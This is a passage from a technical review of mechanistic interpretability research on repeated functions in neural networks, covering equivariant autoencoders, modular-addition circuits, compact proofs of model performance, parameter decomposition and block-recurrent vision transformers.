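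The list of features grows with the number of transformations if it stores a block for each one. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by learning the features separately from how the activations change when the image is transformed. Their autoencoder gives the same features for an image at every angle. A matrix M predicts how a quarter turn of the image changes the activations, and applying M twice predicts the effect of a half turn. One direction d therefore represents four versions of a feature: d, Md, M²d and M³d.

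The table shows how much of the variation in the activations this explains (1 is a perfect prediction), compared with assuming that rotation changes nothing.

| Network and images | Assuming no change | With the learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, drawn shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 |
| Fully connected, drawn shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 |
| Vision transformer, drawn shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 |
| Convolutional, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 |
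| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 |

The first two networks strongly support the idea. But for the galaxy and blood cell networks, the matrix removes only 37% and 48% of the error left by assuming no change. Rotation changes these networks in ways that a single matrix doesn't capture.

Erdogan and Lucic also trained simple classifiers on the features, for example to identify the type of a blood cell. The classifiers did better with the new features than with those of ordinary sparse autoencoders, even though the new method often reconstructed the activations less accurately. Results were similar on artificial data with known features. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that ordinary autoencoders learn directions that match no true feature but help to reconstruct many different inputs. If so, they are another case of a model that produces the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. But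 features can be useful for classification even if the network itself doesn't use them.

### Many curve detectors or one ring?

Gorton's extra curve features make it unclear how many curve detectors there are. An autoencoder may cover a continuous range of orientations with as many directions as it has available. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that on a toy circle, adding directions slightly reduces the training loss, possibly leaving fewer directions for rarer features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that autoencoders often split continuous structures into separate local detectors, and that similarity between directions may not be enough to regroup those detectors.

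In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) therefore group the directions into blocks. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but an active block can use its directions in any combination, so it can represent a whole ring of orientations. In InceptionV1, they found a single block that responded to curves at every angle. They conclude that the curve neurons and Gorton's features are fragments of one continuous structure.

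Fel and colleagues gave the block 16 dimensions, rotated a drawn curve through 360°, and split the block's activity into waves. A wave that repeats once per turn accounted for 59% of the variation, one that repeats twice for 18%, and one that repeats three times for 12%. The second wave has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180°, which could explain why some detectors respond to both. On this account, the curve neurons largely read the same few waves at different phases. Fel and colleagues note a similar structure in language models that add modulo a number.

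An analyst can use this method without specifying that the relevant transformation is rotation, and it gives a shorter description of the activations than a list of detectors does. But each of the ten neurons has its own stored weights, so they aren't an artefact of an autoencoder. The ring describes what the layer represents, but an analyst still needs something like the weight rule to explain how the network computes that representation.

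Some networks respond the same way at every angle without any rotated copies of features. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to recognise objects from the coordinates of points on their surfaces, using 16 rotated versions of each object. A transformer's attention step gives every pair of points x and y a score proportional to xBy, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the points' lengths and the angle between them, so it doesn't change when both points rotate together. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 1, and after a quarter turn to (0, 1) and (−1, 1) it is still 1. In the trained networks, the pattern of attention stayed almost the same when the object turned. Because one set of weights can handle every angle,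 a search for families of similar neurons could miss the symmetry.

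## One function evaluated at many angles in a network that adds modulo a number

A rule relates the weights of the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, but nobody has a formula for what the detectors compute together. Such a formula exists for a small network that adds two numbers modulo 59. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons in each group of about a hundred evaluate the same function at different angles, and that their weighted sum approximates an integral with a simple exact value.

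### Numbers as angles

Adding modulo 59 is like moving a hand round a clock with 59 positions. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues took apart a small transformer trained on modular addition and found that it places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle

A = 2πka/59

At frequency 1, the numbers go around the circle in their usual order. At frequency 12, the order is 0, 5, 10 and so on, because 5 × 12 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59.

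The network scores a possible answer c by computing cos(A + B − C), where A and B are the two inputs' angles and C is the angle of c. The correct answer scores 1. An answer that is too large by 5 scores 0.99 at frequency 12 but −0.99 at frequency 18, so a few frequencies together can single out the right answer. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

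This account didn't explain how the fully connected layer gets from two separate angles to their sum. Earlier researchers had run the layer on every pair of numbers and confirmed that it does this. Yip and colleagues don't count such a check as any understanding of the layer.

### Neurons that differ only in phase

In Yip and colleagues' transformers, the attention step always averages the two inputs, so the real work happens in a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. For most of these neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variation in the input. The neuron's weight for the number a is roughly proportional to cos(A − φ), where the phase φ is the angle to which it responds most strongly. Averaging over the two inputs gives

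½cos(A − φ) + ½cos(B − φ) = cos((A − B)/2) · cos(u − φ), where u = (A + B)/2

The neuron thus receives u, which is half the angle that the answer requires, so the layer has to double it. A clue to how it does this is that each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase φ, since its output weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(C − 2φ). This phase relation held almost exactly in the trained network (R² above 0.99).

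Neurons with the same frequency therefore differ only in phase and overall size. If we sort the neurons by phase and the input numbers by their position on the circle, the input weights resemble an unrolled convolution on a ring. However, the phases are unevenly spaced, and the filter isn't local because it is a cosine wave that covers the whole ring. Each neuron also stores its own weights, so the network contains copies of the function rather than reusing a single one.

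The frequency groups also resemble each other. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, renumber the inputs so that every neuron has frequency 1, as the order 0, 5, 10 does for frequency 12. Neurons from different groups, and even from different kinds of network, then show the same pattern.

If we ignore small deviations, this lets us describe each neuron by its phase, size and group instead of by 59 input weights and 59 output weights.

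### Doubling an angle with an integral

Take the possible answer c = 0, whose angle is 0. We can set aside the factor cos((A − B)/2), which is the same for every neuron in a group. A neuron with phase φ then contributes ReLU(cos(u − φ)) · cos(2φ). If there were a neuron at every phase, the total over the full circle would be

∫ ReLU(cos(u − φ)) · cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2u)

The right-hand side contains the doubled angle. The proof takes four steps:

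1. Measure phases from u by writing φ = u + θ. The neuron's response becomes ReLU(cos θ), and cos(2φ) becomes cos(2u)cos(2θ) − sin(2u)sin(2θ).
2. The sine part adds up to zero, because sin(2θ) has opposite signs at θ and −θ, while the response is the same at both.
3. ReLU(cos θ) is zero unless θ lies between −π/2 and π/2. This leaves cos(2u) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ over that range.
4. Since cos θ · cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), the integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

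For any other answer, the same steps give (2/3)cos(2u − C), which is highest when C = A + B. The result keeps its sign even if the factor we set aside is negative, because moving φ by half a turn leaves cos(2φ) unchanged.

A real layer has only a limited number of neurons. Here are eight evenly spaced ones for u = 30°:

| Phase φ | Response | cos 2φ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
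| 45° | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |
| 135° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 225° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 315° | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.366. Multiplying by the spacing, π/4, gives 0.287, while the exact integral is 0.333.

To see where the error comes from, we can write the response as a sum of waves:

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½cos θ + (2/π)(cos 2θ/3 − cos 4θ/15 + cos 6θ/35 − …)

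The integral keeps the cos 2θ term and removes all the others. Eight neurons can't do this perfectly, because at steps of 45° the cos 6θ term is indistinguishable from the cos 2θ term, so part of it leaks into the result. This leak is (1/35)/(1/3) = 3/35, or 8.6%, of the signal, and the next is 1/33. At u = 0 all the leaks have the same sign, so they add up and make the result 18% too large. With 16 neurons, the largest leak is only 1/65 of the signal.

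### How closely the trained layer matches

Yip and colleagues treated each neuron as a rectangle under a curve. The neuron's weights set the width, and the function's value at the neuron's phase sets the height. They worked with only the |x|/2 part of ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, since the x/2 part integrates to zero. When they tried every input, the sum of the rectangles' areas differed from the integral by only 3% to 5% of the integral's average size.

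The phases are spaced irregularly. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about what random phases would produce. But 116 random phases with equal weights would typically miss by around 30%, so the trained weights and phases must compensate for much of the unevenness.

The researchers also bounded the error without trying every input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so its height within a rectangle can differ from the value at the neuron's phase by at most twice the distance from that phase. They added up these worst cases, plus an allowance for imperfect phase doubling, to get one error bound for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. The bounds for the four frequencies were between 48% and 70%. A bound of 100% would be worthless, because replacing the integral with zero would do as well.

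Once the phases and widths are known, the number of steps needed to bound the error grows in proportion to the 512 neurons and 59 numbers. By comparison, running all 3,481 input pairs through one of the layer's weight matrices alone takes 228 million multiplications. However, the bounds are at least ten times the true error. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues found no fast way to account for this.

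The bounds also cover only the main part of the layer's computation, so they don't prove that the network adds correctly. In that part, the factor cos((A − B)/2) is near zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle, so the whole group contributes almost nothing. The trained network largely avoids this weakness because each neuron has a second, smaller wave at twice its main frequency, which helps the correct answer in those cases. The phase of this wave also follows from φ, so the neurons still share one function, but that function is more complicated than a single cosine.

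The pattern was less consistent in networks trained from other random starts. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Of those 100, 78 followed the phase-doubling rule closely at every frequency, and 54 passed the researchers' test for evenly spread phases.

### Judging an explanation by the proof it permits

The idea of testing an explanation with a bound that takes little compute comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They propose that a good explanation should permit a short proof that the network performs well. Like description length, this is a measure of brevity, but it counts the steps needed to check the proof instead of bits.

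Each proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain program never overestimates a network's accuracy, whatever its weights, and a record of running that program on a particular network. The record is by far the longer part, so the number of operations the program performs serves as the length of the proof. Without understanding the network, an analyst can either run it on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation, or guarantee an accuracy of 0% with no computation. Understanding the network should allow a better trade-off between the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees.

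Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copy whatever receives the attention. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees:

| Strategy | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
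|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs left fewer of the network's free parameters unexplained, but their guarantees were weaker. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method can evaluate a mechanistic explanation no matter how someone found it.

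The main obstacle is noise in the weights. A single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one, describes which numbers attract attention, and replacing the attention matrix with that pattern causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several smaller matrices. An analyst who simplifies each of those separately has to assume, when proving a bound on the error, that the leftover parts combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the guarantee useless.

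As a simpler example, a hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in size, but a proof that doesn't use their signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to accumulate. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case. This matters for any network with approximate copies, since a short proof has to account for every small difference between them.

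### Other networks that repeat one function

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to networks that combine two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Instead of phases on a circle, these networks use small sets of vectors, and each rearrangement permutes the vectors within a set. For one common type of circuit, the smallest set has five vectors. The circuit needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors, and all 25 neurons follow the same formula.

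This repetition makes the proof short. In an idealised network that follows the formula exactly, all 14,400 input pairs are equivalent, so checking one is enough. The program then only has to bound the difference between the ideal network and the real one. It took 0.75 seconds on average, versus 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks.

It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks lacked some of the pairs or didn't follow the formula consistently. An earlier explanation of the same task never produced a useful guarantee. Experiments that altered the network's activations had seemed to support that explanation, but they gave similar results on a network where the explanation could not be true. A failed proof is weaker evidence, because the explanation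 may be right and the bounding technique too crude.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested the account of modular addition more directly in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a fully connected network with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23, and again found doubled phases spread evenly round the circle. They then swapped the activation function without retraining. The network still got every sum right with |x| or x² in place of ReLU, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing. The integral predicts this result, because evenly spread phases cancel the contribution of x and leave that of |x|.

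A wide enough layer doesn't need exact spacing. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases and matched output weights gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports neurons that each have a single frequency, with evenly spread phases, in a network that adds modulo 3 and modulo 5 at the same time. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone doesn't always settle on one frequency.

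The wave representation also appears in networks with quite different designs. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) finds waves that depend on the sum of three numbers in a recurrent transformer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the products of waves needed for addition in an image generator. These results support the use of angles but don't establish that the networks double an angle by the same integral.

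### What still has to be done by hand

Yip and colleagues call their approach "highly labour intensive" and say that it needs automated tools to be practical. They also knew from the start that the task was addition modulo 59, that waves were the right way to look at the weights, and that the layer doubled an angle. They only had to notice the relation between the phases and recognise the sum as an integral.

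An analyst may not need all of this knowledge. Within a frequency group, each neuron's input weights are a mixture of the same sine and cosine waves, so the group's input weights span only two dimensions. An analyst who didn't know which input stood for which number could plot the inputs in those two dimensions and see 59 points on a circle. From the plot, the analyst could recover the ring and the neurons' phases, but would first have to separate the groups and would still have to find the integral.

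*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) appears to be the closest attempt so far at automating these proofs, and it identifies writing each one by hand as the key bottleneck. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes the activity of several layers with one list of features. The paper gives a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. At each layer, the recipe multiplies the error from the previous layer by the most that the current layer could amplify it, then adds the current layer's own error.

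On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the bounds were useful within a single fully connected layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while the error in reproducing the activations increased by a fifth. But the recipe handles each feature separately, so it would not detect a hundred neurons evaluating one function.

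## Splitting a language model's weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights that carry out a network's computations, whereas crosscoders describe the activations those computations produce. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to a language model with 67 million parameters. Unlike weight masks, the method doesn't require a list of functions to look for, so it might find a repeated function that nobody expected.

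### Networks with known parts

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition. They write all of a network's weights as one long list θ and look for components P₁, P₂ and so on, which are lists of the same length that add up to θ. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then keeps the few components with the largest effects and trains them to reproduce the output without the others.

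The method also penalises components for high rank. A rank-one matrix measures how strongly the input matches one pattern and adds that much of another pattern to the output. A matrix of rank 5 needs five such operations.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose parts they knew. One network compresses 40 inputs, few of which are active at a time, into 10 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Only the weight columns of the active inputs are useful, so the correct decomposition has one component per input. The method found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.996) but were only 93.5% as long as they should have been. Singular value decomposition could not have found them, because it splits a matrix with 10 rows into at most 10 parts.

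In another toy network, 50 ReLU neurons compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs. The computation for each input is spread across several neurons that also handle other inputs, so studying the neurons one at a time would not reveal the 100 functions. The method found a component for each function. Braun and colleagues then switched off half of the components. The output changed only slightly if the components for the active inputs stayed on, but the error rose sharply if those were switched off too. Some components also helped compute the function for a second input. When the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, the components spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

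The method was impractical for larger networks because every component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the analyst had to choose in advance how many components an input should use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large components with rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, called subcomponents. It also trained a function to predict which subcomponents each input needs, then shrank the others by random amounts and checked that the output stayed the same. It recovered the known parts of the earlier toy networks and of two harder ones.

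Bushnaq and colleagues cite later work by others that applied this second method to one layer of the language model GPT-2 small and used it to find induction heads in a toy transformer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next.

Removing random amounts of each subcomponent was too lenient a test for language models. Someone who chose the amounts deliberately could make the output worse than random guessing by removing only subcomponents that the method had marked as unimportant.

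### Importance, removal and an adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore trains against an opponent. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ. Each subcomponent uvᵀ reads the pattern v from the input and writes the pattern u to the output. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave over. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate functions that share neurons.
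2. Run the model on a text. A second network reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is any number from 0 to 1, and run the model again. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole whatever r is. If g is 0, r alone decides how much of it remains.
4. Choose r in two ways, at random and by an adversary that adjusts it to make the output as wrong as possible.
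5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the total of five losses.

| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error under adversarial removal | D(original output, output with the adversary's r) | 0.5 |
| Error under random removal | D(original output, output with random r) | 0.5 |
| Number of important subcomponents | Σ gᵖ, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequent use of a subcomponent | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + N), averaged over tokens | 0.0001 |
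| Size of the remainder | Average of Δ² over all weights | 10,000,000 |

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities for the next token have changed and is 0 if they haven't. The sums run over all subcomponents, and N is the total of gᵖ for one subcomponent over the batch of text. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the third loss closer to a count of important subcomponents.

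The fourth loss, the simplicity penalty, favors splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. Even a rank-one matrix can do this, for example one job when the input matches v and another when it matches the opposite of v. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, a subcomponent that is fully important at half of them contributes 16,384 × log₂(16,384), or about 229,000, before averaging. Two subcomponents that are each fully important at a quarter of the tokens contribute 2 × 8,192 × log₂(8,192), or about 213,000, so splitting the two jobs reduces the penalty by about 7%.

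A function may also need several subcomponents, possibly in different layers. An optional last step groups subcomponents that tend to matter at the same tokens, by minimising a description length:

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens at which group i matters, and rᵢ is its total rank. A group matters whenever any of its subcomponents does. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify one of the k groups. The analyst chooses α, the penalty for each unit of rank.

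Suppose there are 1,024 groups, α is 5, and two subcomponents each matter at 100 tokens. Describing them separately takes 200 × (10 + 5) = 3,000 bits. If they matter together at 80 tokens, the merged group matters at 120 tokens and takes 120 × (10 + 10) = 2,400 bits, so merging shortens the description. If they matter together at only 20 tokens, the merged group matters at 180 tokens and takes 180 × 20 = 3,600 bits, so they should stay separate. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because they could usually make sense of single subcomponents. They also didn't tune α carefully.

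### Could the second network do the work?

Going by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. A network this large might solve part of the task itself, by switching on whichever subcomponents happen to produce the right answer.

A reader raised a similar worry about learned masks when Apollo Research, which developed the first of these methods, announced it online. The researchers replied that the function choosing the masks can be arbitrarily powerful. A subcomponent counts as unimportant only if the output stays the same however much of it remains, so the masks can't help compute the output by switching it off. This is a good answer, but only to the extent that the decomposition withstands the adversary.

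### How well the pieces reproduce the model

The language model has four layers with six attention heads each. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices, which were all except those that convert tokens to and from activations. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token.

The table shows the model's loss on new text with the remainder Δ removed from the model. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

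| Subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row means that 205 subcomponents per token do about as well as the full model did 12% of the way through training. So the short description captures much of what the model does, but leaves out many of the small improvements it learned later. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10%, though the models are so different that the figures are hard to compare.

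They also compared their method with transcoders by replacing the fully connected part of all four layers at once. A subcomponent and a transcoder unit have different sizes, so they counted the active parts in three ways. By all three counts, their method increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. However, they had trained their method to match the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to imitate one layer at a time. When they trained both methods on the same objectives, theirs no longer had a clear advantage. The transcoders tended to do well only on the objective they were trained on, while the subcomponents did better on objectives they were not trained on.

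A clearer difference appeared in feature splitting. When a sparse autoencoder or transcoder gets more units, it often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. This makes reuse harder to find, because an analyst sees several units where the network uses a single function. Apollo Research's announcement gives the example of a layer that applies one linear map, which a transcoder can approximate with ever more specialised units. Components can't keep splitting in this way if they have to add up to the original weights.

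Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training decompositions with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as their main one. In each, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once in a million tokens. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 units used nearly all their units.

The results against the adversary are much weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues let a new adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, so it had to find general flaws instead of exploiting noise in a single text. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after about 20 steps of adjustment, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore ruin the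 output.

Requiring complete resistance would be too strict, as discussed earlier, but Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater resistance is achievable. They say it is unclear whether the present level is enough to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model. The same doubt applies to the reply about the second network, because importance values that hold up under random removal can still be wrong about some combinations.

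### Attention functions that span several heads

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and takes more information from tokens whose keys match the query. Researchers often study heads one at a time. Each of the six heads has its own part of the query and key matrices, but a subcomponent can extend across all six parts.

For two tokens with activations x and x′, the attention score in a head is a sum over all pairs of query and key subcomponents. Each pair contributes

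(x · v_q) (u_q · R u_k) (v_k · x′)

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens match the patterns that the subcomponents read. The middle factor is specific to the head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. An analyst can therefore see how a pair of subcomponents affects attention at each distance in each head.

In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent matters at 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. Together, they raise attention to recent tokens in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed this query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. The heads seem to differ in what information they pass on from those tokens, though the evidence is weak.

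This is a modest example of the method grouping a repeated function. Several heads store separate weights for attending to recent tokens, and the decomposition describes them with one pair of subcomponents. This works because the heads read the same pattern from the same token, so their weights fit into one rank-one matrix.

The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at a different range in each head. So a subcomponent can take part in more than one function, and an analyst looking for modules has to consider which other subcomponents it works with.

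Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because two key subcomponents respond to those words. These query-key pairs act mostly in two of the heads. One of them often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so the detector that the decomposition reveals is rather crude.

### One subcomponent at many tokens

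A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a single subcomponent can serve thousands of positions. The method shows what function each part of these shared weights computes and at which tokens it matters. It doesn't have to discover that the weights are shared, because the transformer's design guarantees this.

Bushnaq and colleagues used this sharing to edit the model. They found a subcomponent that matters when the model is about to complete an emoticon such as ":)". By changing the pattern it writes, they made the model much more likely to continue emoticons with the letter "o". This single change to the stored weights affected emoticons throughout the text, as one would expect if the weights are reused. For comparison, they trained a small correction to the same weight matrix. With 947 training examples, it had fewer side effects than the manual edit. They say they chose this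 task because the model had few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

The method is less good at connecting steps that take place at different tokens, because it groups subcomponents only by whether they matter at the same token. The query and key parts of an induction head may never matter at the same token, since the query part works at the current token and the key part at an earlier one. The method would then not group them together.

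If a transformer stores a fact in both its lower and upper layers, as Wang and colleagues inferred, the decomposition should also contain separate subcomponents for each copy. The grouping step would join them if they often mattered at the same token, but it would also join subcomponents with unrelated functions if they met that condition.

### What the objective would return for an unrolled convolution

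Neither Braun and colleagues nor Bushnaq and colleagues decompose an unrolled convolution, so the following answer is a deduction from the method's objective, not an experimental result.

The layer applies a 5 by 5 filter at 576 positions of a 28 by 28 image, with all 576 × 784 weights written out. Shuffling its neurons doesn't harm the result, because none of the losses depends on their order, but the result does depend on which parts of the layer each image uses.

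Suppose the layer has ReLU neurons without biases, and a typical image turns on 30 of them. If a neuron's output is zero, reducing all its weights by the same factor keeps the output at zero. Each row of the matrix can then be one subcomponent, which matters only when its neuron is on. This gives 576 subcomponents, of which 30 matter on a typical image. All 576 contain the same 25 filter values, each in a different window.

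If only a few pixels are non-zero in each image, the natural subcomponents are the columns instead, as in the toy network with 40 inputs. The column for a pixel away from the border contains all 25 filter values, one for each neuron that takes it as input. The filter again appears hundreds of times, and the method still doesn't link its appearances.

A third possibility is that every image uses the whole layer. All 576 subcomponents would then always be important, and many different sets of rank-one matrices would work equally well. Because the subcomponents always matter together, grouping them would shorten the description, and the method would return the original matrix as one large component.

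One of the harder toy networks tested in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* comes close to this case. It has an identity matrix in the middle, which passes every value on unchanged. An identity matrix is the simplest unrolled convolution, whose filter is a single 1. Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, discussed such a network with Filan in *41*, a podcast interview. Sharkey said the right answer for the middle matrix was one component, because every input uses all of it.

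The method gains nothing from the repetition in any of these cases. If 576 unrelated filters replaced the 576 copies and turned on equally often and in the same combinations, the decomposition would still have 576 subcomponents with 30 important on a typical image, and its penalties would be the same. The losses depend on how often subcomponents matter and how much removing them changes the output, not on how similar their weights are.

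### Why description length doesn't help

This is surprising for a method based on description length, since repetition makes a convolution's description so short. It happens because Bushnaq and colleagues' grouping cost leaves out the length of the list of components. They note that this list has to be stated only once, so its length becomes negligible for a large data set.

For the convolution, stating 14,400 local weights at 32 bits each takes 460,800 bits. Naming the 30 important subcomponents out of 576 takes about 275 bits per image, or 275 million bits for a million images. Sharing one filter would save almost all of the 460,800 bits, but that is less than 0.2% of the total. For an analyst who has to work out what each subcomponent does, however, the list of subcomponents takes the most effort.

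The part of the penalty that depends on rank isn't lower when rows share a filter either. Thirty active rows have a total rank of 30 whether they contain the same filter or thirty different ones. The 8 by 8 convolution with the filter (1, 2, 3) has rank 8, the same as a typical 8 by 8 matrix of random numbers. Filan similarly notes that measuring simplicity by rank gives the identity function and a complicated rotation the same score if they act on the same number of dimensions.

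Another reader of Apollo Research's announcement questioned how the rank penalty follows from description length, since someone who needs to know only which components are active does not need a separate number for each unit of rank. One of the researchers agreed that this part of the argument was still unsatisfying. The field still lacks a general measure of simplicity, which would have to rate 576 copies of a filter as hardly more complicated than one.

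Filan also asked why the method should prefer to reuse components across inputs, since an input that needs components 1, 3 and 5 and another that needs 2, 4 and 6 each use only three. Sharkey agreed with Filan's explanation that the components have to match what the network does. If the network uses the same weights for both inputs, training should push the two sets of components together. An unrolled convolution uses different weights at each position, so nothing pushes the copies together.

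### The same filter, stored once

The answer changes if the program stores the filter once and applies it at every position. Apollo Research wrote in its announcement that adapting the method to convolutional networks should be mostly straightforward, except that different components might need to be active at different coordinates of the input. It had not yet built such a version.

If importance is estimated at each position, the 25 stored weights could form one rank-one subcomponent that matters at 30 of the 576 positions. This would show both the filter and where it affects the output. The same function would therefore yield either one subcomponent or 576, depending on how the program stores the weights.

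An analyst could compare the subcomponents after the decomposition. But for the unrolled convolution with ReLU neurons, the subcomponents are just the rows of the matrix, so the analyst would still have the original problem of matching filters whose inputs are in an unknown order.

The decomposition would be more useful where copies share neurons. For example, Braun and colleagues' network uses 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. Its neurons mix these 100 functions, but the learned components largely separate them. An analyst could run each component on its own input with the same series of values and check whether all 100 give the same outputs. As with the two adders, matching outputs would not prove that the components are strict copies, because each function uses its own combination of neurons and may approximate ReLU slightly differently.

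## Replacing the layers of a vision transformer with a few repeated blocks

A convolution applies the same filter at many positions within one layer. A network could also repeat a function across consecutive layers, with each layer computing it from its own weights. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, looked for this kind of repetition in vision transformers.

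A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a class token that gathers information about the whole image. A stack of layers, often 12, then updates all the tokens. Each layer uses attention to exchange information between tokens and a small fully connected network to process each token separately.

As in most language models, the layers don't share weights with each other, so any repetition along the depth has to come from training.

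### The block-recurrent hypothesis

Let f_ℓ(x) be the network's state after ℓ layers, meaning the values of all its tokens for image x. The block-recurrent hypothesis is that a few blocks, each built like a single layer, can reproduce every one of these states:

average of ‖f_ℓ(x) − B_k^(n_k) ∘ … ∘ B₁^(n₁)(x)‖ ≤ ε, with n₁ + … + n_k = ℓ

The average is over natural images, and B₁^(n₁) means applying block B₁ n₁ times in a row. The number of blocks, k, has to be much smaller than the number of layers. For example, a substitute for a 12-layer network might apply one block seven times and another five times. It would take as much computation as the original but store a sixth as many weights in its layers.

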